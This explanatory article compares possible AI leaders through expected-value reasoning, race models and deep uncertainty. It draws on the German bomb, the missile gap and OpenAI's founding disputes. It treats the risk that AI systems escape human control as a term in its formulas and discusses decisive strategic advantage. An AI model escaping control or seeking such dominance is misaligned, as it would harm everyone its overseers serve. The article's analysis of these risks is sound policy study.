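# Comparing possible AI leaders: expected value, bias and robust choice

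## How possible AI leaders are compared

Whoever first builds very powerful AI may gain a great deal of power over everyone else. Some strategists conclude that governments, donors and engineers should help one country or company get there first, because the outcome would be worse if another did. In most versions of this argument, the favoured leader is the United States or an American company, and the feared one is China. The argument compares futures that nobody has seen, and anyone who accepts or rejects it is putting rough numbers on those futures, even if they never write the numbers down.

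### Who counts as a leader

An AI leader here is the country, company or group that first controls AI systems powerful enough to shape what happens to everyone else. People usually mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most mental work at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence, which would do it far better.

How much power a lead would bring is less settled. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the strongest term in 2014, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning an edge large enough to achieve "complete world domination". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority", and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz, in an analysis for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, treats these terms as equivalent and doubts that a lead in AI would deliver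 such an advantage. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but failed to get the governments it wanted there. A country that came first in AI could gain little more than a stronger position in negotiations.

The comparison already shapes policy discussion in Washington. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on the model of the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. President Donald Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect these statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* and argue against the policy behind them. They grant that it is reasonable to worry, as Aschenbrenner did, that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule last indefinitely. This fear makes the policy more persuasive,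 because a good deal of danger can look worth accepting if that is the alternative. They quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that officials might "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" rather than fall behind a rival.

### Three questions that tend to run together

Whether such a gamble makes sense depends on who is likely to lead, what follows if they do, and how much a given action changes either. Advocates of racing often address one of these questions and assume the answers to the others. Mateusz divides the usual American argument into four claims: that some possible AI system would give a superpower a decisive advantage, that it would be good for the United States to have it, that the United States can get it soon enough to justify the effort, and that racing for it remains the best option even after other countries react. Someone can be quite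 sure of the second claim and still reject the fourth.

*Who is likely to lead* depends partly on what is measured. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog essay, divides the contest into computing power, models and applications, and puts total American computing power at about ten times China's. That lead carries over to models and applications only if computing power limits them, and a country with fewer chips might still put AI to work in its factories sooner.

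What happens after one side takes the lead gets less attention. In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks what would follow if the United States reached AGI a year or two before China. Unless the leader uses that time to do something the rival cannot undo, the rival catches up and the lead has only delayed it. Any value that an analyst puts on "a future led by A" therefore depends on an assumption, usually unstated, about how A uses its lead.

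*How much an action changes* is the hardest question to answer, because the other side responds. The Manhattan Project gave the United States the bomb first, but it also prompted the Soviet Union to build its own.

### The expected-value formula

The standard way to put these questions together is to calculate an expected value, the average of the possible outcomes with each one weighted by its probability. For a strategy *s* and possible leaders *i*:

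$$EV(s) = \sum_i P(i \text{ leads} \mid s) \times (1 - R_i(s)) \times V_i$$

P(*i* leads | *s*) is the probability that actor *i* comes first if the strategist follows strategy *s*, such as racing, standing back, or seeking an agreement. For each strategy, the probabilities must add up to one, so an analyst who thinks nobody might pull decisively ahead needs a row for that case too.

The loss-of-control risk, R*i*(*s*), is the probability that the AI systems escape human control with catastrophic results when *i* leads and the strategy is *s*. It depends on the leader because some developers may be more careful than others, and on the strategy because hurrying may make all of them less careful.

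V*i* is the value of the future if actor *i* leads and humans keep control. The conditional outcome is how good or bad the future is expected to be if a given actor leads, and it combines this value with the risk that humans lose control. A leader with admirable aims but careless engineers can therefore score below one with worse aims but careful engineers.

A scale for comparing values needs two fixed points. A common choice sets human extinction at 0 and the future after a successful joint project at 1, where a joint project means that rival states build the most advanced AI together, or restrict it together, instead of racing. This scale assumes that the joint project's future is better than extinction. It also treats every loss of control over AI as extinction, so a world where people live on under the rule of machines scores 0 too. Values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Someone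 who thinks a single free country would govern better than a committee of rivals can give that country 1.1, and a permanent tyranny could be worse than extinction and so have a negative value. The joint project scores 1 only if it keeps control of what it builds, so its expected value is somewhat less than 1 even for someone who is sure it will happen.

Rendall and his co-authors list three dangers of racing: being overtaken, provoking a war, and losing control of the AI. The formula's probabilities cover being overtaken and R covers losing control, but no term covers a war over AI. An analyst who takes that risk seriously must add a term or lower the values. The formula also holds V*i* fixed across strategies, although winning through secrecy and emergency powers may change a government.

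### A worked example

Suppose that a future led by A is worth 0.8 and one led by B is worth 0.6. A has a 60% chance of leading and B has a 40% chance. Leaving aside loss of control, the expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.72. If a strategist speeds A up and raises its chance to 70%, the expected value rises to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74.

So ten points of extra probability that A leads, which would be a remarkable achievement for any single policy, raise the expected value by 0.02, from 0.72 to 0.74. If speeding A up also adds a risk R of losing control, whoever leads, the gain disappears when (1 − R) × 0.74 = 0.72, which is at R = 2.7%. On these numbers, the push does more harm than good if it adds more risk than that. This threshold is called a break-even value, the value of one input at which two strategies come out equal and beyond which the preferred one changes.

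If the value of B's future is changed to 0 and everything else stays the same, the push raises the expected value from 0.48 to 0.56, and the break-even rises to about 14 points.

| Value of B's future | Expected value, A at 60% | Expected value, A at 70% | Added risk that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 points |
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 2.7 points |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 7.7 points |
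| 0 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 14.3 points |
| −0.5 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 31.7 points |

A and the size of the push are the same in every row, so the value given to the rival's future determines how much risk a race can justify. When that value is −1.2, the expected value before the push is exactly zero, and the calculation would justify a race at any risk short of certain catastrophe. Someone who accepts a double-digit risk for a gain of this size must believe that a future led by the rival is worth roughly nothing.

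The break-even calculation can also start from the added risk and solve for the value of B's future. If speeding A up adds 5 points of risk, it is worthwhile only if B's future is valued below about 0.45. If it adds 10 points, the threshold falls to about 0.18. This form is probably more useful for most readers because it turns a vague dislike of the rival into a number they can try to defend.

For simplicity, the example starts from no risk and treats both leaders as equally careful. If both already carried a 10% loss-of-control risk, the break-evens would shrink by a tenth, to 2.4 and 12.9 points, because some of the futures at stake would be lost anyway. If B never lost control of its systems and A lost control a quarter of the time, A's 0.8 would be worth 0.6 in expectation, and there would be no reason to prefer A.

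A's starting position has little effect on the break-even, since raising A's chance of winning from 30% to 40% adds the same 0.02 as raising it from 60% to 70%. It matters more when comparing a race with an agreement. An essay in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out that a nation confident of winning has every reason to race, while two nations at rough parity must each take the possibility of losing seriously and may both do better to call the race off. With the values above, a race that A is 95% likely to win is worth 0.79, and an even race is worth 0.70. If B's future is valued at 0, the drop is much larger, from 0.76 to 0.40. Fear of the rival therefore supports racing when A is well ahead, and otherwise supports a deal.

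### Whether racing adds risk

All this assumes that a race makes loss of control more likely, which is disputed. Aschenbrenner argued nearly the reverse, that a healthy lead gives the leader time it can "cash in" for safety work at the critical moment. On that view, speeding A up could reduce the risk of losing control, making it a gain on both counts. This would require a large lead and a leader willing to use it for safety work. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that the leader would be willing, noting that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether such systems would do what their makers intend.

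The oldest formal treatment, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), points towards more risk. It models teams that can each gain speed by cutting precautions. A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a rival's victory is 40% as bad as disaster. In the worked example, A's supporters have an enmity of 0.25 if B's future is worth 0.6, which is three quarters of the 0.8 that A's is worth, and an enmity of 1 if B's future is worth nothing.

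Each team picks a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI turns out well if it wins. Skill varies at random between 0 and μ, and the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more than losing, where *e* is enmity. The loss from the cut is ε times the chance that the team would have won anyway, which is 1/*n* with *n* teams. When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety if that figure exceeds 1. Suppose there are two teams and μ = 0.5, so that safety levels can affect who wins more than skill does. At an enmity of 0.25, both teams choose full safety and disaster never happens. At an enmity of 1, safety falls to 0.25 and the race ends in disaster three times out of four.

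That model's conclusion is partly built into its payoffs, but it shows a problem with the simple formula. Under the formula, a strategist who places a low value on the rival's future should accept more risk, and if both sides reason this way, they will actually take more risk. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a related result for the United States and China. In its basic version, mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both end up sabotaging. A therefore cannot set P(*i* leads | *s*) by its own effort alone. If A's push provokes an equal push from B, A's chance of leading stays at 60%, and the added risk remains without the gain of 0.02.

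There is little direct evidence on behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. The data did not support the preregistered comparison between levels of risk, or any role for participants' own risk preferences. Choices in a game are quite different from decisions in a laboratory or a ministry, but the result fits the worry that the trailing side cuts corners. This matters when comparing leaders because a push for A makes B the trailing side.

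### When nobody agrees on the numbers

A break-even of 2.7 points is useful only to someone who can tell 2 points of added risk from 4, and the best survey data suggest that nobody can. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalysed the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who had estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk also asked 241 AI language models, whose answers clustered around 10%, but warns that they probably repeat published human estimates and so cannot settle the question. Even if everyone agreed on this figure, it would only give the overall level of risk, while the formula requires the difference in risk between leaders and how much a given strategy changes that risk.

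Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases where the spread of outcomes across many similar instances is known, as in insurance, and used "uncertainty" where no such group of instances exists because the situation is "in a high degree unique". The arrival of the first superintelligence seems to be a case of uncertainty. However, defenders of expected value can cite Knight's remark that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into odds anyway, and acts on them as on any other probability.

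Forty years later Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people don't act as if they assign probabilities to uncertain events. In one of his examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, as if red were more likely. Offered "red or yellow" against "black or yellow", the same people typically choose "black or yellow", as if black were more likely. No set of probabilities fits both choices, yet people make them deliberately and stand by them. Many decision theorists call this a mistake, but Ellsberg thought it a sensible response to knowing too little.

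The modern term is deep uncertainty, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines roughly as a situation in which the parties to a decision do not know or cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of outcomes. The choice of an AI leader meets every part of this definition. Analysts disagree about how rivals respond to a race (the model), who will lead and how likely loss of control is (the probabilities), and what a future under the other side would be worth (the value of outcomes).

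Minimax regret is a way to choose a strategy without using probabilities. The chosen strategy is the one whose worst shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest. Robust decision-making (RDM), which grew out of work by Lempert, Popper and Bankes in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, is a way to find where each strategy fails by testing it under very many combinations of assumptions.

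## The feared German atomic bomb and the missile gap

Nobody can yet check an estimate of who will lead in AI, or of what would follow. In some past cases, however, people backed a leader because of what they believed about a rival, and historians later found out how accurate the belief was. The United States built the atomic bomb largely because its scientists feared that Germany would get one first, but Germany had no serious bomb programme. From 1957 the United States hurried to build long-range missiles because many of its analysts expected the Soviet Union to have far more of them, but the Soviet Union still had only four launchers in 1961.

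### The race against Germany

German scientists split the uranium atom in 1938. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist, had thought of the nuclear chain reaction five years earlier and had kept the idea secret because of what it might lead to. In August 1939 he and Albert Einstein prepared a letter to President Roosevelt, which Einstein signed. Einstein (1939) reported that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over, and that a senior German official's son was attached to a Berlin institute that was repeating American work on uranium. He called a bomb "conceivable" but "much less certain" than other uses of the discovery (reprinted in Carnegie Endowment, 2005).

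The letter did not reach Roosevelt until October (Library of Congress, 2020). Serious funding followed only two years later, after much British persuasion (Haydn Belfield, *Are you really in a race?*, 2022). The American programme, which became known as the Manhattan Project, cost 0.4% of the country's GDP in its peak year.

The Americans knew very little about the German bomb program. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) describes how scientists set up an informal intelligence network in 1942 and learned almost nothing they could use. The following summer, the government gave the job of gathering intelligence to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. Many physicists believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The little evidence they had supported this belief. The Germans were collecting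 heavy water, an ingredient for one kind of reactor, and HistoryNet notes that they quickly rebuilt the Norwegian plant that produced it after Allied attacks damaged the plant.

Germany had already scaled back. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, date the army's withdrawal from uranium research to early 1942, when the war was turning and it needed weapons quickly. In June Albert Speer, the armaments minister, became convinced that an atomic bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The rocket programme cost 2 billion marks, and the entire nuclear effort about 10 million. Popp and colleagues conclude that the physicists never understood how a bomb would work, and that a German bomb programme "was never started". But Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks the physicists did what they could with the materials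 they had. Neither side believes that Germany made the industrial effort a bomb required.

It is harder to say when the Allies could have known this. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, claims that by summer 1942 British intelligence had traced the Norwegian heavy water to two addresses, at least one of them purely academic, and did not tell the Americans. Even if that is right, tracing the heavy water to two addresses would not have ruled out a larger programme elsewhere. Preston (2017) argues that the Allies had only fragmentary evidence and could not be sure there was no threat until shortly before Germany surrendered.

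The strongest evidence came in November 1944, when Alsos, an intelligence mission that followed the advancing armies, captured papers in Strasbourg. Its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany "had no atom bomb and was not likely to have one" soon, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb* reports.

### Whether the project was right in 1942

Supporters of the decision in 1942 reasoned roughly in terms of expected value, though nobody wrote it down that way. They thought Germany had a substantial chance of being ahead and that a German monopoly on the bomb would be about as bad as anything could be.

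An example with invented numbers illustrates how strong that argument was. Suppose a world in which Germany never gets the bomb is worth 0.8 and a world under a German monopoly is worth 0. An American bomb would prevent three quarters of that loss by deterring Germany, but introducing nuclear weapons early, in the middle of a war, would do 0.05 of harm. If Germany has a 20% chance of success, the American project gains 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.12, well over the harm it does. The break-even probability is about 8%. If Germany's chance is only 1%, the gain is 0.006 and the project does much more harm than good.

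| Chance of a German bomb | Gain from an American bomb | Net of a cost of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.120 | +0.070 |
| 8.3% | 0.050 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.006 | −0.044 |

A well-informed physicist in 1942 could easily have put the chance above 8%. Popp and colleagues think that Germany might have produced a few plutonium bombs by 1944 if it had begun a determined programme by about the middle of 1940, so the danger was real when Einstein wrote. Allied scientists in 1942 had no way to know that Germany had let the opportunity pass. Waiting for proof was also risky. The bomb took about three years to build even after the early research, so proof of a German bomb might have come too late for the Allies to respond. Even the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022), an article written to discourage this kind of alarm, grants that the scientists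 were "surely right" to push for the project given what they knew.

That seems correct, but it depends on how much harm the project did. Belfield thinks the American effort may have brought nuclear weapons forward by a decade, and that the Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because its spies had copied so much. If the bomb had arrived after Stalin's death in 1953, Belfield suggests, the great powers might have found it easier to agree on controls. Belfield admits this is guesswork. Still, someone who puts the harm at 0.15 instead of 0.05 needs a 25% chance of a German bomb to justify the project. The Allies also had other ways to lower Germany's chances, such as sabotage, which they used to blow up the heavy-water plant in Norway.

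Better intelligence would have been very valuable. With the numbers above, building the bomb without knowing whether Germany would succeed is worth 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07. If spies could have found this out for certain, the United States could have built the bomb only in the one case in five where it was needed, which is worth 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.05) = 0.11.

### After the German threat disappeared

By the end of 1944 the chance of a German bomb was close to zero, and many scientists had lost their original reason for joining the project. Belfield, following Daniel Ellsberg's memoir, names one who resigned because of this, the Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat. Rotblat had been unhappy for some time but had stayed because he "could not be sure that the Germans would not find a shortcut", as quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

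*Rotblat Account* lists the reasons colleagues gave for staying. The most common was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these scientists would discuss the bomb's use after the test. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most had no moral worries and were content to let somebody else decide. He could not argue with them at the time because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos, where the scientists designed the bomb, insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. His cover story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

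The argument about Japan deserves to be taken seriously because a shorter war might have saved a very large number of people, but it was different from the argument about Germany. Houghton writes that American intelligence had dismissed Japan as an atomic threat, so there was no rival bomb to forestall or deter. The argument therefore depended on comparing the use of the bomb on Japan with other ways of ending the war, and the fear of Hitler was irrelevant to that comparison. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom the museum quotes, describes a gradual shift from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon. Groves may have changed his aim even earlier. Rotblat recalls him saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then America's allies.

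A project of this size is hard to stop because it acquires new purposes and people whose work depends on it. Belfield thinks stopping one is probably harder than not starting it, and gives a later example. In 1949 Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and other leading physicists strongly opposed building the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The government overruled the physicists, who kept working on the bomb.

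### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent, and in October it launched Sputnik, the first satellite. In November the Gaither Report, prepared for the American government, warned of a "missile gap". Americans feared that a large Soviet missile force could destroy their bombers on the ground and leave the United States unable to strike back, or could frighten it into giving way.

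*Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history edited by Bird and Bird, compares the official forecasts from early 1960 with the number of launchers that analysts later worked out.

| Date | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Forecast agreed by the agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

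The forecasters had little direct evidence. In an estimate from August 1960, printed as the State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid–1965*, they admitted that they could not positively identify any operational launch site outside the test range. They reasoned instead from Soviet factories, Soviet doctrine and what they took Soviet leaders to want. Air Force intelligence believed that those leaders wanted enough military superiority to dictate to the United States or destroy it, and forecast 700 launchers by mid-1963. The head of the CIA expected 400, and the Army and Navy 200.

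This is a serious problem for anyone comparing leaders, because the formula treats the probability that a rival leads and the value of the future if it does as separate inputs. The Air Force derived the probability largely from its opinion of the value. It reasoned that because the Soviets wanted to dominate the world, they must be building the missiles to do it. Reasoning this way counts a low opinion of the rival twice. The Air Force also had a budgetary motive, since a bigger Soviet missile force meant more money for it. Ellsberg, who worked with the Air Force at the time, remembers that his colleagues suspected the Army and Navy of keeping their estimates low to hold down Air Force spending, and that some used the word "treasonous".

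The best argument in the 1960 document came from the Army's intelligence chief, who said his colleagues should treat the failure to find missiles as evidence that there were few, not as a lack of evidence. Analysts had by then reviewed about 95 suspected locations. One analyst estimated that a Soviet programme of the feared size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that American intelligence was missing the evidence, which was hard to disprove while large parts of the Soviet Union had not been photographed.

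Satellite photographs largely settled how many launchers the Soviet Union had. In June 1961 the official estimate was still 50 to 100. By September, in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the agencies had cut it to between 10 and 25, although the Air Force still estimated about 50. The agencies also forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963. The true figure was 91, so the analysts forecast fairly well when they had photographs.

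### How Ellsberg learned the number

Ellsberg, who devised the urn puzzle about unknown probabilities, was then a RAND analyst working on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack. In an interview with The Real News Network, he describes hearing the new figure at the Pentagon from people who should not have told him. He could not tell his colleagues at RAND, because they would all have lost their access to secret material. He had heard that as late as August, the general in charge of America's nuclear bombers believed there were 1,000 Soviet ICBMs.

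Ellsberg remembers the new figure as four. The September estimate does not give that number, so he may have heard a count of the missiles seen, or attached a later figure to the memory. The exact number hardly matters to his argument, which was about Soviet aims. In the years since their first test, when a surprise attack might have been feasible, the Soviets could have built many more missiles and had chosen not to. For Ellsberg this "virtually demolished" the belief that they were bent on conquest like Hitler's. The discovery should have lowered the probability that the Soviets would lead and raised the value that Americans gave to a future in which they did.

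Neither change affected American plans much. The American Prospect (1994) reports that President Kennedy, who had warned of the gap as a senator, was quickly convinced that the United States was ahead. But officials then reviewed the planned American forces against the new estimates, and Raymond Garthoff, who took part, later pointed out that they asked only whether the forces were adequate, not whether there might be too many. The United States built 1,000 of the new Minuteman missiles. By Ellsberg's account, the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, could not justify more than about 400, but thought Congress would impeach him if he asked for fewer than 1,000.

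Someone could defend this as prudence. The September estimate still assumed that the Soviet Union wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practical, and the Soviet force did grow quickly after 1961. Ellsberg believes that Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, would have accepted a low limit on both sides. We can't know whether he would have, because the United States didn't seriously try for one.

### Belfield's lesson for AI

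Belfield warns people who work on AI safety that they might one day become convinced that a rival, most likely China, had a more than 10% chance of reaching AGI first, and support an American crash programme in response. If the rival was not racing, the programme's main effect would be to make a dangerous technology arrive sooner. Belfield advises them to make sure they are in a race, to be suspicious when the evidence for it is secret, and to remember that governments cannot run such a programme without scientists.

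Whether a 10% chance is enough to justify the programme depends on the value of the rival's future. In the illustration above, a rival's victory is worth nothing, so the break-even is 8% and a 10% chance is enough. If the rival's future is worth 0.6 and everything else stays the same, the break-even rises to 33%. Deciding whether to join a race therefore requires an estimate of that value as well as evidence that the race exists.

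One reader of the essay saw hindsight bias in it, arguing that scepticism about the rival is not obviously the right response to uncertainty when the possible outcome is a nuclear-armed Hitler. Belfield agreed that the early decisions were defensible, but found it more troubling that the build-up continued after the truth came out. This reply is convincing for the missiles but weaker for the bomb, because the war with Japan gave people a new reason to continue.

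Another reader complained that the two main cases had been picked because they fit the argument. Belfield adds the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, when American analysts expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the Soviets had about 30 of the feared type. But intelligence agencies have also underestimated rivals. Houghton writes that American experts thought 1953 was the earliest probable date for a Soviet atomic bomb, and the Soviets tested one in 1949. Belfield conceded that the essay shows only that mistaken races happen, and that nobody has counted how often. The essay is therefore a reason to check the next alarm, but not to assume it will be false.

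Checking a rival's progress may be harder for AI than it was for missiles. Belfield suggests watching whether the rival's leading researchers stop publishing, where its computing power is and what its government spends. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can fairly easily fake advances in AI and so provoke others into chasing something that does not exist. China does have an AI industry, so the missile gap is a closer parallel than the German bomb. The open questions are how fast China is moving and what it wants, and American analysts got both wrong about the Soviet Union for about four years.

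Another objection was that most of the danger from AI comes from accidents, so any rival, even a well-meaning one, would be enough to create a deadly race. If so, the risk that a rival will lose control of its AI is a reason to want to beat it, but a country that speeds up to do so faces the same risk. The United States kept control of the missiles it built in response to an imaginary gap, but a country that rushed to build superintelligence for an equally bad reason might lose control of it.

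## OpenAI and its rivals: founders who each distrusted the others' lead

Fear of who might lead also shaped the companies that build today's most advanced AI. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in 2015 largely because they did not want Google to develop powerful AI first. They soon began to distrust one another, and people who left OpenAI founded three competitors: Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence. Much of their reasoning is now public because Musk's 2024 lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's own blog revealed many of the founders' emails.

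### The fear of Google

In May 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX. Altman thought nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, whose compiler checked every email against the originals. Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026) describes Musk as "obsessed" with the danger from Google, but in this exchange Altman raised it.

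Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory led by Demis Hassabis, in 2014. Musk testified in 2026 that Google had all the money, computers and talent, and that "There was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In a November 2015 email, he proposed calling the new laboratory "Freemind", to contrast with DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* lists the email among the trial exhibits. Three months later, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of succeeding would probably pass 10% within two or three years, and that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors".

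That is the same 10% at which Belfield worried that people would support a crash programme, and the US Air Force similarly overestimated its competitors during the missile gap. The released emails also contain very little about why a future led by Hassabis would be so bad. When the collection appeared, one reader asked why, and others could suggest only that Google owned DeepMind and that Hassabis was a champion at Diplomacy, a board game that rewards well-timed betrayal. The founders may have discussed better reasons by phone, and some passages remain blacked out. Still, they committed themselves to a race because they placed a low value on the rival's future, a judgment they hardly defended in writing.

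In February 2018 Musk's adviser Shivon Zilis told him there was "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed Hassabis down, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*. Musk doubted that he could slow Hassabis down.

### Who would control OpenAI

By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed billions of dollars for computing power, and a for-profit company to raise the money. OpenAI (2024) says that Musk then demanded majority equity, "absolute control" and the job of chief executive. Musk's own email of 13 September is less extreme. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and described a board of up to sixteen on which he would keep about 25% of the influence. But Altman told the jury that Musk would not sign a contract making the control temporary, according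 to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026).

The other founders nearly accepted anyway. A draft share table from that month gave Musk 51.2% of the company. According to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*, co-founder Greg Brockman wondered in his journal whether they wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", but also noted that Musk was famous, rich and smart.

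On 20 September the scientist Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman. They agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". For the same reason, they said, it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. They had doubts about Altman too, and asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" They also admitted that the prospect of making money had kept them from pressing the question of control earlier. Musk ended the talks nine minutes later.

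The 2026 trial added evidence against both Musk and Altman. Altman testified that when his co-founders asked what would happen to OpenAI if Musk died while in control, Musk suggested that control might pass to his children. Sutskever confirmed that in 2023 he had written a memo to OpenAI's board accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The board dismissed Altman, but Sutskever then backed his return because, he said, he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports both accounts and Altman's denial that he is dishonest.

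The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict did not settle whom to believe. Most of this testimony came from people with a great deal of money at stake. The emails of 2017 are better evidence because the founders wrote them before the lawsuit, although OpenAI chose which ones to publish on its blog.

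### Musk's estimate of zero

In January 2018 Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He forwarded them an analysis by Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for him at Tesla. Karpathy pointed out that DeepMind had spent about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and that Google's parent company, with a net income of about $20 billion, could easily afford it. He added that an organisation that published its research but was too poor to compete might be helping Google "for free". He preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, and Musk agreed that no other option had a chance of rivalling Google.

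Like the Air Force's missile estimates, this forecast came from someone who would have gained from the remedy. Musk made his best-known estimate in December 2018, after he had left OpenAI's board and had less to gain. He said that "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", OpenAI had a 0% chance of being relevant, "Not 1%", and went on to say that it needed billions of dollars a year.

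OpenAI made that change. In March 2019 it announced a capped-profit company, and Altman told Musk that it was already discussing an investment of several billion dollars. Because Musk's 0% estimate applied only if OpenAI did not change, it can't be counted as a failed forecast, and he was probably right that donations would not have been enough. But a few days after the estimate, he wrote without any conditions that OpenAI "will only get further behind", and he was wrong about that.

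### Three more companies

Seven former leaders of OpenAI, including Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. Its case for building the most advanced models itself, which it set out in its 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety*, begins from the belief that powerful AI is probably coming whatever any one company does. Some dangers may appear only in very capable systems, and some safety methods work only on large models, so researchers need access to such models to study them. A company at the front can also influence what governments require and what competitors do. Anthropic admitted that this involves a difficult trade-off, because research on large models could speed up the technology it is meant to make safe. (It makes a related argument about democracies staying ahead of China.)

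Musk founded xAI in 2023. At its launch he argued that the safest AI would be one that tried to understand the universe, because it would find a world with humans more interesting than one without them. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. The company promised to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, so that commercial pressure could not make it compromise on safety.

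Each founder promised to avoid a fault they saw in someone else's company, but the promise was hard to keep. OpenAI began as a nonprofit so that it would not have to earn a return, and Brockman acknowledged in court that his stake in its for-profit arm may be worth more than $20 billion. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that Musk testified that AI would end up "killing us all" unless it stayed out of reach of people seeking a profit, and later acknowledged that xAI is for-profit. Staying at the front costs billions of dollars, and investors expect a return, so taking the lead can push a company to seek profit.

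The other objection is that a new team adds competition. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of a race, safety also falls as the number of teams grows. In the earlier example with an enmity of 0.25, two teams choose full safety. A third team lowers the safety level to 0.67, and a fourth lowers it to 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time. This happens even if the new teams are no worse than the others.

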